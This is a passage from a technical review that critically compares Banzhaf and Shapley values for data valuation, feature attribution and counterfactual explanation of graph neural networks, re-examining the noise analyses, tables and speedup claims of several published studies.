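These differences are large, but the experiment compared two estimators as well as two values, using MSR for Banzhaf values and permutation sampling for Shapley values. With 2,000 players and 50,000 evaluations, the formulas above give 32 times as much noise for permutation sampling as for MSR. With weighted reuse, Shapley values would have only about twice as much noise as Banzhaf values. Wang and Jia acknowledge in an appendix that the results also depend on the estimators, and say they chose the best ones known for each value.

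A high correlation between versions also doesn't mean the ranking is correct. All five versions used the same subsets, so they shared any sampling error, which made them agree more. This shared error can be large for MSR. If all the images were equally valuable, and the networks' accuracy varied about two and a half times as much between subsets as between random seeds, the five MSR rankings would still have a correlation of about 0.86. Permutation sampling has less of this shared error. Nothing suggests that sampling error explains the whole result, but the correlation alone cannot rule that out.

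In a second experiment, Wang and Jia controlled the amount of noise by training k networks on each subset and averaging their accuracies. They compared the resulting rankings with references based on k = 50, using 2,000 subsets per value on 200 training examples from the CPU dataset and on 500 CIFAR10 images. Banzhaf values stayed closest to their reference on both datasets over a wide range of k, and also did better than the least core, a method from game theory that isn't a semivalue. The result was similar when the noise came from gradient descent with random changes to the network's weights.

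The Shapley values used as the reference in this experiment were unreliable. For 500 images, 2,000 evaluations are only enough for four shuffles, which leaves noise of 0.71σ in each value. Averaging 50 networks reduces the noise to 0.10σ, still more than twice the 0.045σ that MSR leaves with a single network per subset.

They also ran a small test with exact values to separate the effect of the value from that of the estimator. The test used 10 synthetic training points and a logistic regression, whose training is not random, and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to v(S) for all 1,024 subsets. By the formula for independent errors, the noise in the gap between two players is 0.09σ for Banzhaf values, 0.24σ for Shapley values and 1.41σ for leave-one-out. The weights alone therefore make the noise for Shapley values 2.7 times that for Banzhaf values. This difference matters, but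 it is far smaller than the contrast between 0.856 and 0.038.

### Finding the mislabelled examples

A ranking should be useful as well as stable. Wang and Jia tested whether low values identify mislabelled examples by flipping 10% of the labels in 13 datasets and flagging the 10% of examples with the lowest values. The F1 score combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that are flagged. Random flagging would score about 0.10. Each value had a budget of 100,000 samples. Beta(4,1) is a Beta Shapley value that favours small coalitions.

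| Dataset | Banzhaf | Shapley | Beta(4,1) | Leave-one-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.193 | 0.135 | – | 0.165 |
| FMNIST | 0.156 | 0.135 | – | 0.164 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.220 | 0.152 | – | 0.086 |
| Click | 0.206 | 0.116 | – | 0.096 |
| Fraud | 0.470 | 0.650 | 0.590 | 0.157 |
| Creditcard | 0.270 | 0.260 | 0.280 | 0.113 |
| Vehicle | 0.450 | 0.410 | 0.420 | 0.123 |
| Apsfail | 0.490 | 0.470 | 0.420 | 0.096 |
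| Phoneme | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.236 | 0.115 |
| Wind | 0.360 | 0.570 | 0.520 | 0.073 |
| Pol | 0.470 | 0.440 | 0.400 | 0.097 |
| CPU | 0.350 | 0.460 | 0.480 | 0.107 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.422 | 0.512 | 0.471 | 0.153 |

Banzhaf values come first on six of the 13 datasets, more than any other method, and beat Shapley values on eight. Wang and Jia say that Banzhaf values perform best overall. But Shapley values come first on Fraud, Wind and 2DPlanes, and also beat Banzhaf values on CPU. On Fraud and Wind they win by about 0.2, a much larger margin than Banzhaf values have over Shapley values on any dataset. As a result, Shapley values have a slightly higher average score, 0.35 compared with 0.33.

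The number of players seems to matter. On the four largest datasets, which come first in the table, Banzhaf values average 0.19 and Shapley values 0.13. On the nine smaller ones, with 200 training examples each, the averages are 0.39 and 0.44. We would expect this pattern if noise from permutation sampling makes Shapley values perform worse. At 100,000 evaluations, that noise is 0.06σ for 200 players and 0.20σ for 2,000, while the noise of MSR is 0.006σ for both.

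The CIFAR10 score also shows that a stable ranking can be of little use. Banzhaf values score 0.22, twice as good as chance but still low, even though they ranked the images very consistently in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different networks, so the comparison is only rough.

Banzhaf values did better than Shapley values when Wang and Jia rescaled both to lie between 0 and 1 and used them as weights for sampling training examples. Networks trained with Banzhaf weights were more accurate on 12 of the 13 datasets and equally accurate on 2DPlanes. Their average lead was less than one percentage point. It was 2.4 points on Fraud, where Shapley values had been much better at finding the mislabelled examples, and 0.5 points on MNIST, well within the standard errors of nearly three points.

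### Which coalition sizes carry the signal?

The detection scores suggest why the most robust value may not be the most useful. Equal weights protect best against noise when one player's lead over another is the same at every coalition size, as in the worst case that defines the safety margin. If the lead is much larger at some sizes, a value that gives those sizes more weight can separate the players better, even though noise affects it more.

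In data valuation, the difference between a good and a bad example is often larger in small training sets. One wrong label can change a model trained on ten examples a lot, but it usually has very little effect on one trained on a thousand. If the difference is ten times as large in small sets and the noise is the same, detecting it takes only a hundredth as many evaluations.

Kwon and Zou proposed Beta Shapley values in 2021 so that analysts could choose which coalition sizes to favour. Wang and Jia point out that Kwon and Zou's experiments used only deterministic training, so the design of Beta Shapley values does not account for noise in v. Wang and Jia's own results with noisy training still support the emphasis on small coalitions.

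| Value | Sizes it favours | Average F1 on eight datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(16,1) | very small | 0.38 |
| Beta(4,1) | small | 0.42 |
| Shapley | none | 0.43 |
| Banzhaf | middle | 0.38 |
| Beta(1,4) | large | 0.17 |
| Beta(1,16) | very large | 0.13 |
| Leave-one-out | only the largest | 0.11 |

These averages cover the smaller datasets except 2DPlanes, for which the paper lists identical scores and standard errors for Beta(4,1) and Beta(1,4), and again for Beta(16,1) and Beta(1,16). This looks like a copying error. On the other eight, values that give more weight to large coalitions do little better than chance. Shapley values and Beta(4,1) do slightly better than Banzhaf values, although their estimates are noisier.

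This pattern may not hold for feature attribution and would need to be checked there. In Kwon and Zou's linear model with 100 correlated features, the largest coalition was the most informative. An extra training example usually matters less as the training set grows, but there is no general reason for a feature's effect on a fixed model to shrink as other features become known.

### When the noise depends on the coalition

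The noise can also vary with coalition size, as it usually does when v(S) comes from randomly drawn replacement values. Equal weights are then no longer the most robust.

Suppose the errors are independent, and each feature that joins a coalition multiplies the noise variance by r. Suppose also that i leads j by the same amount in every coalition. To keep the noise in their gap as low as possible, the weight of each coalition must be inversely proportional to its noise variance, so adding a feature has to divide the weight by r. This is exactly what a weighted Banzhaf value does, in which every other feature joins with probability t instead of 1/2. The best choice is

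$$t=\frac{1}{1+r}$$

If r is 1, the noise is the same everywhere and t is 1/2, which gives the ordinary Banzhaf value. If each known feature reduces the noise variance by 20%, r is 0.8 and t is about 0.56, so the best value gives slightly more weight to larger coalitions. With 20 features, the noise in the gap under the ordinary Banzhaf value is then only about 12% above the minimum. If each known feature halves the variance, t is 2/3 and, again with 20 features, the ordinary Banzhaf value has almost three times the minimum noise.

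Li and Yu (2023) developed this idea for data valuation in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*. In their experiments, other weighted Banzhaf values were sometimes more robust than the Banzhaf value. They proved that, for a family of noise distributions they call Kronecker noise, the most robust semivalue is a weighted Banzhaf value whose t depends on the noise. They also extended MSR to these values, so evaluations can still be shared when t is not 1/2.

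This is consistent with the safety margin theorem, because an analyst who can measure the noise at different coalition sizes has more information than the theorem assumes. The result also does not directly support Shapley values, which average over all t from 0 to 1 instead of using a single value.

### Noisy players instead of noisy evaluations

Data valuation has another kind of noise, in which v is exact but some of the players are useless. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* gives an example with a classifier that takes a vote among the five nearest training examples. The researchers added a group of randomly labelled examples far from the rest of the data. The added examples had Banzhaf values of zero, and the Banzhaf values of the original examples did not change. The Shapley values of the added examples were nonzero, and the total for the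 original examples fell by more than 25%.

The reason is again the weight on small coalitions. In a dataset of 50 examples, the one farthest from the test point can vote only if the coalition contains at most four others. Shapley gives coalitions of zero to four other examples a total weight of 10%, while Banzhaf gives them about $4\times10^{-10}$. Under efficiency, the Shapley total stays fixed if the classifier's accuracy does not change, so any value the added examples receive is taken from the original ones. According to the study, a seller in a data market could use this to draw payments away from others by contributing worthless data.

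The same study found no such advantage for Banzhaf values at detecting wrong labels spread through the data. The researchers flipped 5% of the labels and flagged the 5% of examples with the lowest values. The influence function, which is based on gradients, and a version of the Shapley value did substantially better than all the other methods, including Banzhaf values.

However, that Shapley version uses a different v. It scores a coalition by the share of the nearest neighbours with the correct label, while the Banzhaf version scores it only by whether the neighbours' vote is correct. If four of five neighbours are correct, replacing one of them with a mislabelled example lowers the share from 0.8 to 0.6 but doesn't change the vote's outcome. Shapley values based on the vote were also among the methods that did worse, so the gain seems to come from v and not from the Shapley weights.

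Banzhaf and Shapley values performed similarly when both used the vote. When the researchers removed the most valuable examples first to see how quickly accuracy fell, these were often the two best methods. When they built up a training set from the most valuable examples, the game-theoretic methods all performed fairly similarly. These classifiers involve no random training, so the results don't test robustness to noise in v.

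### Noise tests on feature attribution

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of noise in v directly on feature attributions, using the same eight datasets as in their comparison of Banzhaf estimators. They compared Kernel Banzhaf with and without paired samples, MSR, and simple Monte Carlo. They added independent Gaussian noise to every v(S) an estimator used, increased the noise in steps, and measured the squared error relative to the exact values.

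Kernel Banzhaf had the lowest error when the noise was low. As the noise grew, the unpaired version and MSR caught up with it, while simple Monte Carlo did worse at every noise level. On the four small datasets, the researchers found a similar pattern for how well the estimates fit the regression that defines the Banzhaf values. They plot the errors but don't tabulate them, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences.

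The four-feature game shows the same pattern. The table gives m times the variance of the estimate for A when m is large. Each entry is the sampling variance from the earlier comparison plus a noise term, which is 16σ² for simple Monte Carlo and 4σ² for the other two methods.

| Estimator of A's Banzhaf value | σ = 0 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple Monte Carlo | 0.54 | 0.58 | 1.98 | 16.5 |
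| MSR | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 4.2 |
| Kernel Banzhaf | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 4.1 |

Kernel Banzhaf removes most of the sampling error but none of the noise, so its lead over MSR disappears once noise makes up most of the total error. At σ = 1, where the noise is larger than the full prediction of 0.84, a better regression would barely reduce the error.

The calculation also explains how simple Monte Carlo could beat MSR on all eight datasets without noise and then lose its advantage when noise was added. For a nearly additive model, simple Monte Carlo has the smaller error only if σ is less than the standard deviation of v over all coalitions divided by $\sqrt{n-1}$. With the 79 features of the NHANES health survey, that limit is about 11% of that standard deviation.

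Liu and colleagues also ran two tests that an appendix describes as adversarial. In the first, they added noise only to coalitions that contain one randomly chosen feature. In the second, they instead chose the feature with the largest relative error in a run without noise. The methods ranked in the same order as before.

These tests are milder than their name suggests. Half of all coalitions contain the chosen feature, so half of the evaluations have no noise. By the same calculation as above, this halves the noise variance for every feature and every estimator, whichever feature the researchers choose. The tests therefore effectively repeat the original experiment with σ reduced by about 30%. A real adversary would use errors that all shift the results in the same direction, like the systematic shift that changes every semivalue by 2σ.

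The noise tests support choosing Kernel Banzhaf over the other Banzhaf estimators, especially when the noise is moderate. They cannot show that Banzhaf values withstand noise better than Shapley values, because none of them included a Shapley estimator. Testing this would require adding the same noise to the same v for Kernel Banzhaf and a Shapley regression such as Leverage SHAP, then measuring each one's error against its own exact values.

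### Random outputs from language models

Evaluation noise is hard to avoid when the model's outputs are random, as a language model's usually are. Suppose an analyst wants to know which of 20 passages in a prompt lead a model to answer "yes" instead of "no". The players are the passages, and v(S) is the probability of a "yes" when the prompt contains only the passages in S. A single answer gives an estimate of v(S) that is either 1 or 0, so the noise has a standard deviation of up to 0.5.

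With 400 answers, the noise in one attribution is at most 0.05 for MSR, 0.16 for permutation sampling and 0.22 for simple Monte Carlo, according to the formulas above. When MSR uses fixed divisors and subtracts 1/2 from every answer, 0.05 is also the limit for noise and sampling error combined. Each answer then contributes +1 or −1 to the average, and the average of 400 such numbers has a standard deviation of at most 1/√400 = 0.05.

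It may seem natural to ask the model several times for each coalition and average the answers. With MSR this usually wastes part of the budget. If M is the total number of answers and K the number per coalition, the variance of an attribution is about

$$\frac{4}{M}\big(K\,\mathrm{Var}(v)+\sigma^2\big)$$

where Var(v) is the variance of v over all coalitions. Repeats leave the noise term unchanged, because the total number of answers is the same, but they increase the sampling error, because the answers cover fewer coalitions. If v has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the noise one of 0.4, a single answer for each of 400 coalitions gives an error of 0.05. Ten answers for each of 40 coalitions give an error of about 0.10.

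The main guarantees for reuse also hold when answers are random, because a single 0 or 1 is bounded and has the right mean. For 50 passages and a gap of 0.1, about 6,100 answers are still enough for Banzhaf values, and about 14,000 are enough for Shapley values with weighted reuse.

Permutation sampling loses more from this noise. Its guarantee of 76,000 evaluations holds only if adding a feature never lowers v. Random answers can change from 1 to 0 when a passage is added, even if no passage makes a "yes" less likely, so the guarantee then requires 304,000 evaluations. If answers are one word long and the software reports the probability of each possible next word, the analyst can use the probability of "yes" directly, which removes this noise.

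## What did the direct comparison on graph neural networks show?

Chhablani and colleagues claim that Banzhaf values need fewer evaluations, take less time to compute and are more robust to noise than Shapley values. Their experiments use both values to explain how a graph neural network classifies a node, whereas the noise tests on Kernel Banzhaf did not include Shapley values.

### Finding the edges behind a classification

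A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, for example research papers and the citations between them. A graph neural network passes information along the edges to classify a node, for example to predict a paper's topic. A network with two layers uses information from nodes up to two edges away.

The task is to find a counterfactual explanation, which is a set of k edges whose deletion changes the predicted class. The players are the edges around the node, and v(S) is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the edges in S are deleted. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, v(S) is 0.6. Each method scores the edges and uses the k highest-scoring ones as the explanation.

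A coalition here is the set of edges removed from the graph, rather than those kept. This choice doesn't change the exact Shapley or Banzhaf values, because deleting edge i after s others compares the same two graphs as adding it to the n − 1 − s edges that remain, and both values give coalitions of sizes s and n − 1 − s equal weight.

The main tests use three synthetic graphs, each with small patterns attached to a larger base graph. The network has to predict which nodes belong to a pattern.

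- TREE-CYCLES is a binary tree of 511 nodes with 60 rings of six nodes.
- TREE-GRID is the same tree with 80 three-by-three grids.
- BA-SHAPES is a random graph of 300 nodes with 80 "houses" of five nodes. The network also has to tell the top, middle and bottom of a house apart.

Besides Shapley values, the baselines are Random, TopK and Greedy. TopK picks the edges that lower the probability most when deleted alone. Greedy deletes the edge whose deletion lowers the probability most, recomputes the probabilities and repeats.

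The comparison measures quality by fidelity, the share of nodes that keep their predicted class after the deletion, so lower is better. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) uses the same measure. Each score is an average over three runs, each on a random half of the nodes.

### Results by budget

The table shows Banzhaf values without a threshold.

| Graph | k | Fidelity, Shapley | Fidelity, Banzhaf | Fidelity, Greedy | Time, Shapley | Time, Banzhaf | Speedup |
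| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREE-CYCLES | 3 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 188 s | 46 s | 4.1 |
| TREE-CYCLES | 4 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 186 s | 68 s | 2.7 |
| TREE-CYCLES | 5 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 183 s | 84 s | 2.2 |
| TREE-GRID | 3 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 789 s | 224 s | 3.5 |
| TREE-GRID | 4 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 795 s | 452 s | 1.8 |
| TREE-GRID | 5 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 778 s | 746 s | 1.04 |
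| BA-SHAPES | 3 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 520 s | 310 s | 1.7 |
| BA-SHAPES | 4 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 507 s | 469 s | 1.1 |
| BA-SHAPES | 5 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 552 s | 506 s | 1.1 |

Banzhaf values have better fidelity in four of the nine comparisons, Shapley values in four, and one is a tie. Banzhaf's advantage is as large as 0.11, while Shapley's is never more than 0.02. Banzhaf is always faster, but the fourfold speedup in the paper's abstract appears only for TREE-CYCLES at k = 3. The speedup shrinks as k grows and almost disappears on TREE-GRID at k = 5.

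On BA-SHAPES, Greedy matches Banzhaf to within 0.01 at every budget and takes only 57 to 81 seconds. An analyst with a similar graph would have little reason to use Banzhaf or Shapley values without a threshold.

Some of the variation is unrelated to the choice of value. On TREE-GRID, every method, including Random, does worse at k = 5 than at k = 3, although deleting more edges should normally change more predictions. Something besides the budget, perhaps the trained model, probably differed between these runs.

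Chhablani and colleagues also ran Banzhaf with thresholds that suppress coalitions with low v. A threshold of 0.05 cuts the time by 11% to 18% on the two tree graphs. On BA-SHAPES, it cuts the time from 310 to 36 seconds at k = 3 and from 506 to 252 seconds at k = 5. Fidelity never worsens by more than 0.02.

The paper's thresholding theorem subtracts the threshold from v and sets negative results to zero, but the experiments, as described, select coalitions whose v is at least a given fraction of the original class probability. If the code leaves the other coalitions out of the averages, it can miss the most important edge. For example, if only one edge matters, every coalition without it has a v of zero and is excluded. That leaves nothing to compare with the coalitions that contain the edge, and in that case the published algorithm gives the edge a score of zero.

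The comparison also included BGS, a real graph with 333,845 nodes and about 1.8 million edges. Banzhaf was seven to eight times as fast as Shapley. Fidelity at k = 3 was 0.18 for Banzhaf and 0.25 for Shapley, and at k = 4 and k = 5 the two had identical averages and standard deviations. The reported averages and standard deviations are consistent with three runs of 20 nodes each. If that was the sample, the difference at k = 3 comes from four nodes out of 60.

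The last comparison is with CF-GNNExplainer, which learns which edges to delete. It does better than Banzhaf on TREE-GRID, with a fidelity of 0.07 and an average of 1.47 deletions, compared with 0.25 and two deletions for Banzhaf. Banzhaf comes close on TREE-CYCLES and does better on BA-SHAPES, where it deletes three edges and CF-GNNExplainer deletes 2.39 on average. However, the CF-GNNExplainer scores are identical to those that Lucic and colleagues published for three-layer networks, while Chhablani and colleagues explain two-layer networks on the tree graphs, so the methods seem to have explained different models.

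### How many evaluations did each method use?

The Shapley estimates use 50 permutations per node, and the Banzhaf estimates use 1,500 coalitions. These budgets differ. A permutation takes about one evaluation per edge, so the Shapley budget grows with the number of candidate edges, and Chhablani and colleagues do not report that number.

Lucic and colleagues give the average number of edges within three steps of a node on the same graphs, which allows a rough estimate.

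| Graph | Edges within three steps | Evaluations for 50 permutations | Coalitions for Banzhaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREE-CYCLES | 19 | about 950 | 1,500 |
| TREE-GRID | 34 | about 1,700 | 1,500 |
| BA-SHAPES | 1,106 | about 55,000 | 1,500 |

The two-layer networks on the trees use only the edges within two steps, so the real Shapley budgets there were probably smaller. Shapley would then have used fewer evaluations than Banzhaf on TREE-CYCLES but taken two to four times as long. On BA-SHAPES it would have used about 37 times as many evaluations but taken less than twice as long. The timings therefore do not follow the evaluation counts.

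The Banzhaf times are also puzzling, because 1,500 evaluations should take about as long at k = 5 as at k = 3. One possible explanation is that the code evaluates each distinct coalition only once and many nodes have few candidate edges. A set of twelve edges has 220 subsets of size three, 495 of size four and 792 of size five, and these numbers grow at nearly the same rate as the TREE-GRID times. If this explanation is right, the speedup at k = 3 occurs because there are so few sets of three edges. The later runs on noisy graphs do not follow this pattern, so other settings may have changed as well.

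### Coalitions of a single size

The 1,500 coalitions are all the same size, k unless stated otherwise. This matters more than the unequal budgets, because the resulting scores do not estimate Banzhaf values. MSR estimates Banzhaf values only if coalitions are formed by a separate coin toss for each edge. With 34 candidate edges, coin tosses would produce a coalition of exactly three edges about once in three million draws.

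When every coalition has size k, the MSR formula estimates

$$\text{score}_i=\operatorname*{mean}_{|S|=k,\ i\in S}v(S)\;-\operatorname*{mean}_{|S|=k,\ i\notin S}v(S)$$

Both means cover coalitions of k edges, the first with i and the second without it. The score therefore measures how much better it is to delete i than another edge in its place, not what i adds to a coalition. As a result, the scores of all edges add up to zero, so some edges can have negative scores even if no deletion raises the probability.

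The ranking changes too. If $\Delta_s$ is again the average of $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})$ over coalitions S of size s without i and j, then

$$\text{score}_i-\text{score}_j=\frac{n}{n-1}\,\Delta_{k-1}$$

The Banzhaf value averages these differences over all sizes, with most of the weight on the middle sizes. The fixed-size score uses only size k − 1. With k = 1, it gives the same ranking as the TopK baseline.

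The four-feature game with k = 2 shows the effect:

| Player | Mean of v with it | Mean of v without it | Fixed-size score | Banzhaf value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.76 | −0.16 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.21 |
| D | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.21 |

Banzhaf and Shapley values both select C and D, which together are worth 0.60. The fixed-size score selects B and either C or D, which together are worth 0.84, the maximum for any pair. It does better here because it compares players in coalitions of exactly the size needed. On graphs, true Banzhaf values would measure the effect of deleting an edge after about half the neighbourhood is already gone, which is a poor guide to the effect of deleting three edges. The good fidelity scores may therefore be due to the departure from the Banzhaf value.

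The paper's theory doesn't apply to this score, because the top-k guarantee for MSR and the exponential safety margin both assume that coalitions are drawn by coin tosses. For 20 edges and k = 3, Wang and Jia's formula gives the fixed-size score a safety margin of about 12τ, compared with 13τ for the Shapley value and 512τ for the Banzhaf value. Chhablani and colleagues also tried coalitions of size k − 1 and k + 1, and fidelity hardly changed. But these coalitions also had a single fixed size, so the test cannot show how true Banzhaf values would perform.

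The experiments leave out a simpler method, which is to return the sampled set of k edges with the highest v, since each sampled set is already a possible answer. With 19 candidate edges there are only 969 sets of three, so a budget of 1,500 is enough to check them all.

### Random edges and a retrained model

To test robustness to noise, Chhablani and colleagues added 5% or 10% more edges to the graph at random and retrained the network. Averaged over the three budgets, Banzhaf without a threshold had better fidelity than Shapley in ten of twelve comparisons, tied in one and had worse fidelity in one.

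| Graph | Added edges | Shapley | Banzhaf | Banzhaf lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREE-CYCLES | none | 0.387 | 0.350 | 0.037 |
| TREE-CYCLES | 5% | 0.363 | 0.337 | 0.027 |
| TREE-GRID | none | 0.270 | 0.263 | 0.007 |
| TREE-GRID | 5% | 0.340 | 0.287 | 0.053 |
| TREE-GRID | 10% | 0.413 | 0.367 | 0.047 |
| BA-SHAPES | none | 0.400 | 0.367 | 0.033 |
| BA-SHAPES | 5% | 0.407 | 0.390 | 0.017 |

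Banzhaf's lead over Shapley grows with noise on TREE-GRID but shrinks on the other two graphs, so the comparison doesn't consistently show that Banzhaf is more robust. On TREE-CYCLES, both methods do slightly better with the added edges. Setting the threshold to 0.1 improves the average on TREE-GRID at 10% noise from 0.367 to 0.317, but the same threshold eliminates the lead over Shapley on BA-SHAPES.

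The test also does not measure robustness to evaluation noise. After retraining, the graph, the model and therefore v are new, and both methods can evaluate this v without error. Fidelity then measures how well each method explains the new model. A test of robustness would have to compare the explanations before and after the change, or delete edges chosen with noisy evaluations from the noise-free model's input.

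The largest speedup in the paper also comes from these tests. Chhablani and colleagues say that Banzhaf with a threshold of 0.1 is more than 30 times as fast as Shapley on BA-SHAPES at k = 3. In the table they cite, Shapley takes 627.02 seconds and Banzhaf takes 26.85, which makes Banzhaf about 23 times as fast. They also say it is more than 10 times as fast on TREE-GRID with 5% added edges, but the factor calculated from the times is 8.9. Most of the gain on BA-SHAPES comes from the threshold, since Banzhaf without one is only 1.6 times as fast as Shapley. They did not test Shapley with a threshold, although one can be applied to any semivalue.

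In the experiments, scoring edges by sampling small sets of deletions gave counterfactual explanations about as good as those from 50 permutations, and it took less time in every comparison. Using a threshold often made it much faster. These results are useful for finding counterfactuals, but they are not evidence about Banzhaf values.

### Faster Shapley values on graphs

Work on Shapley values alone shows how much timings depend on the code. *GNNShap* (Akkas and Azad, 2024) estimates Shapley values of edges with a regression like Kernel SHAP, but also removes edges that cannot affect the prediction and evaluates many coalitions at once on a graphics processor.

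On the citation graph Cora, where nodes had 159 candidate edges on average, GNNShap explained 100 nodes in 6.68 seconds, using 10,000 coalitions per node. An earlier Shapley method, GraphSVX, took 908 seconds with 1,000 coalitions. When Akkas and Azad rebuilt GraphSVX's sampling scheme inside GNNShap's framework, it took 24 seconds with 10,000 coalitions. A better implementation can thus give a much larger speedup than the fourfold one that Chhablani and colleagues attribute to Banzhaf values.

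Chhablani and colleagues have not revised their preprint since February 2024, and no replication seems to have appeared. Later research on graphs has mostly continued to use Shapley values. *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (2025) uses them to decide which edges can be removed, *QGShap* (2025) proposes computing them with quantum algorithms, and *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026) compares GNNShap with two other methods in particle physics. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) compares seven counterfactual methods, none based on Shapley or Banzhaf values, on 18 datasets. *Going with the Flow* (2025) uses graph neural networks to approximate Banzhaf values.

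### A matched test

A fair comparison would use the same trained network, candidate edges and number of evaluations for both values. It would estimate Banzhaf values with Kernel Banzhaf and Shapley values with a paired regression, and run both in the same batched code. It would also include the fixed-size score and the best sampled set as separate methods, since either might beat both values at finding counterfactuals.

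The small graphs are small enough that researchers could check the estimates against exact values. Nineteen edges form 524,288 coalitions, and evaluating them all would take about 3.5 seconds per node at the speed GNNShap reached on Cora. Researchers could then count how many evaluations each estimator needs to find the top k edges by its own exact values, and separately check which top k changes more predictions.

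One way to test robustness is to train several networks on the same graph with different random seeds, choose edges using one network and delete them in the others. Another check is to count how many of the chosen edges belong to the rings, grids or houses, as Lucic and colleagues do, because deleting edges can change a prediction without revealing the pattern the network was trained to recognise.
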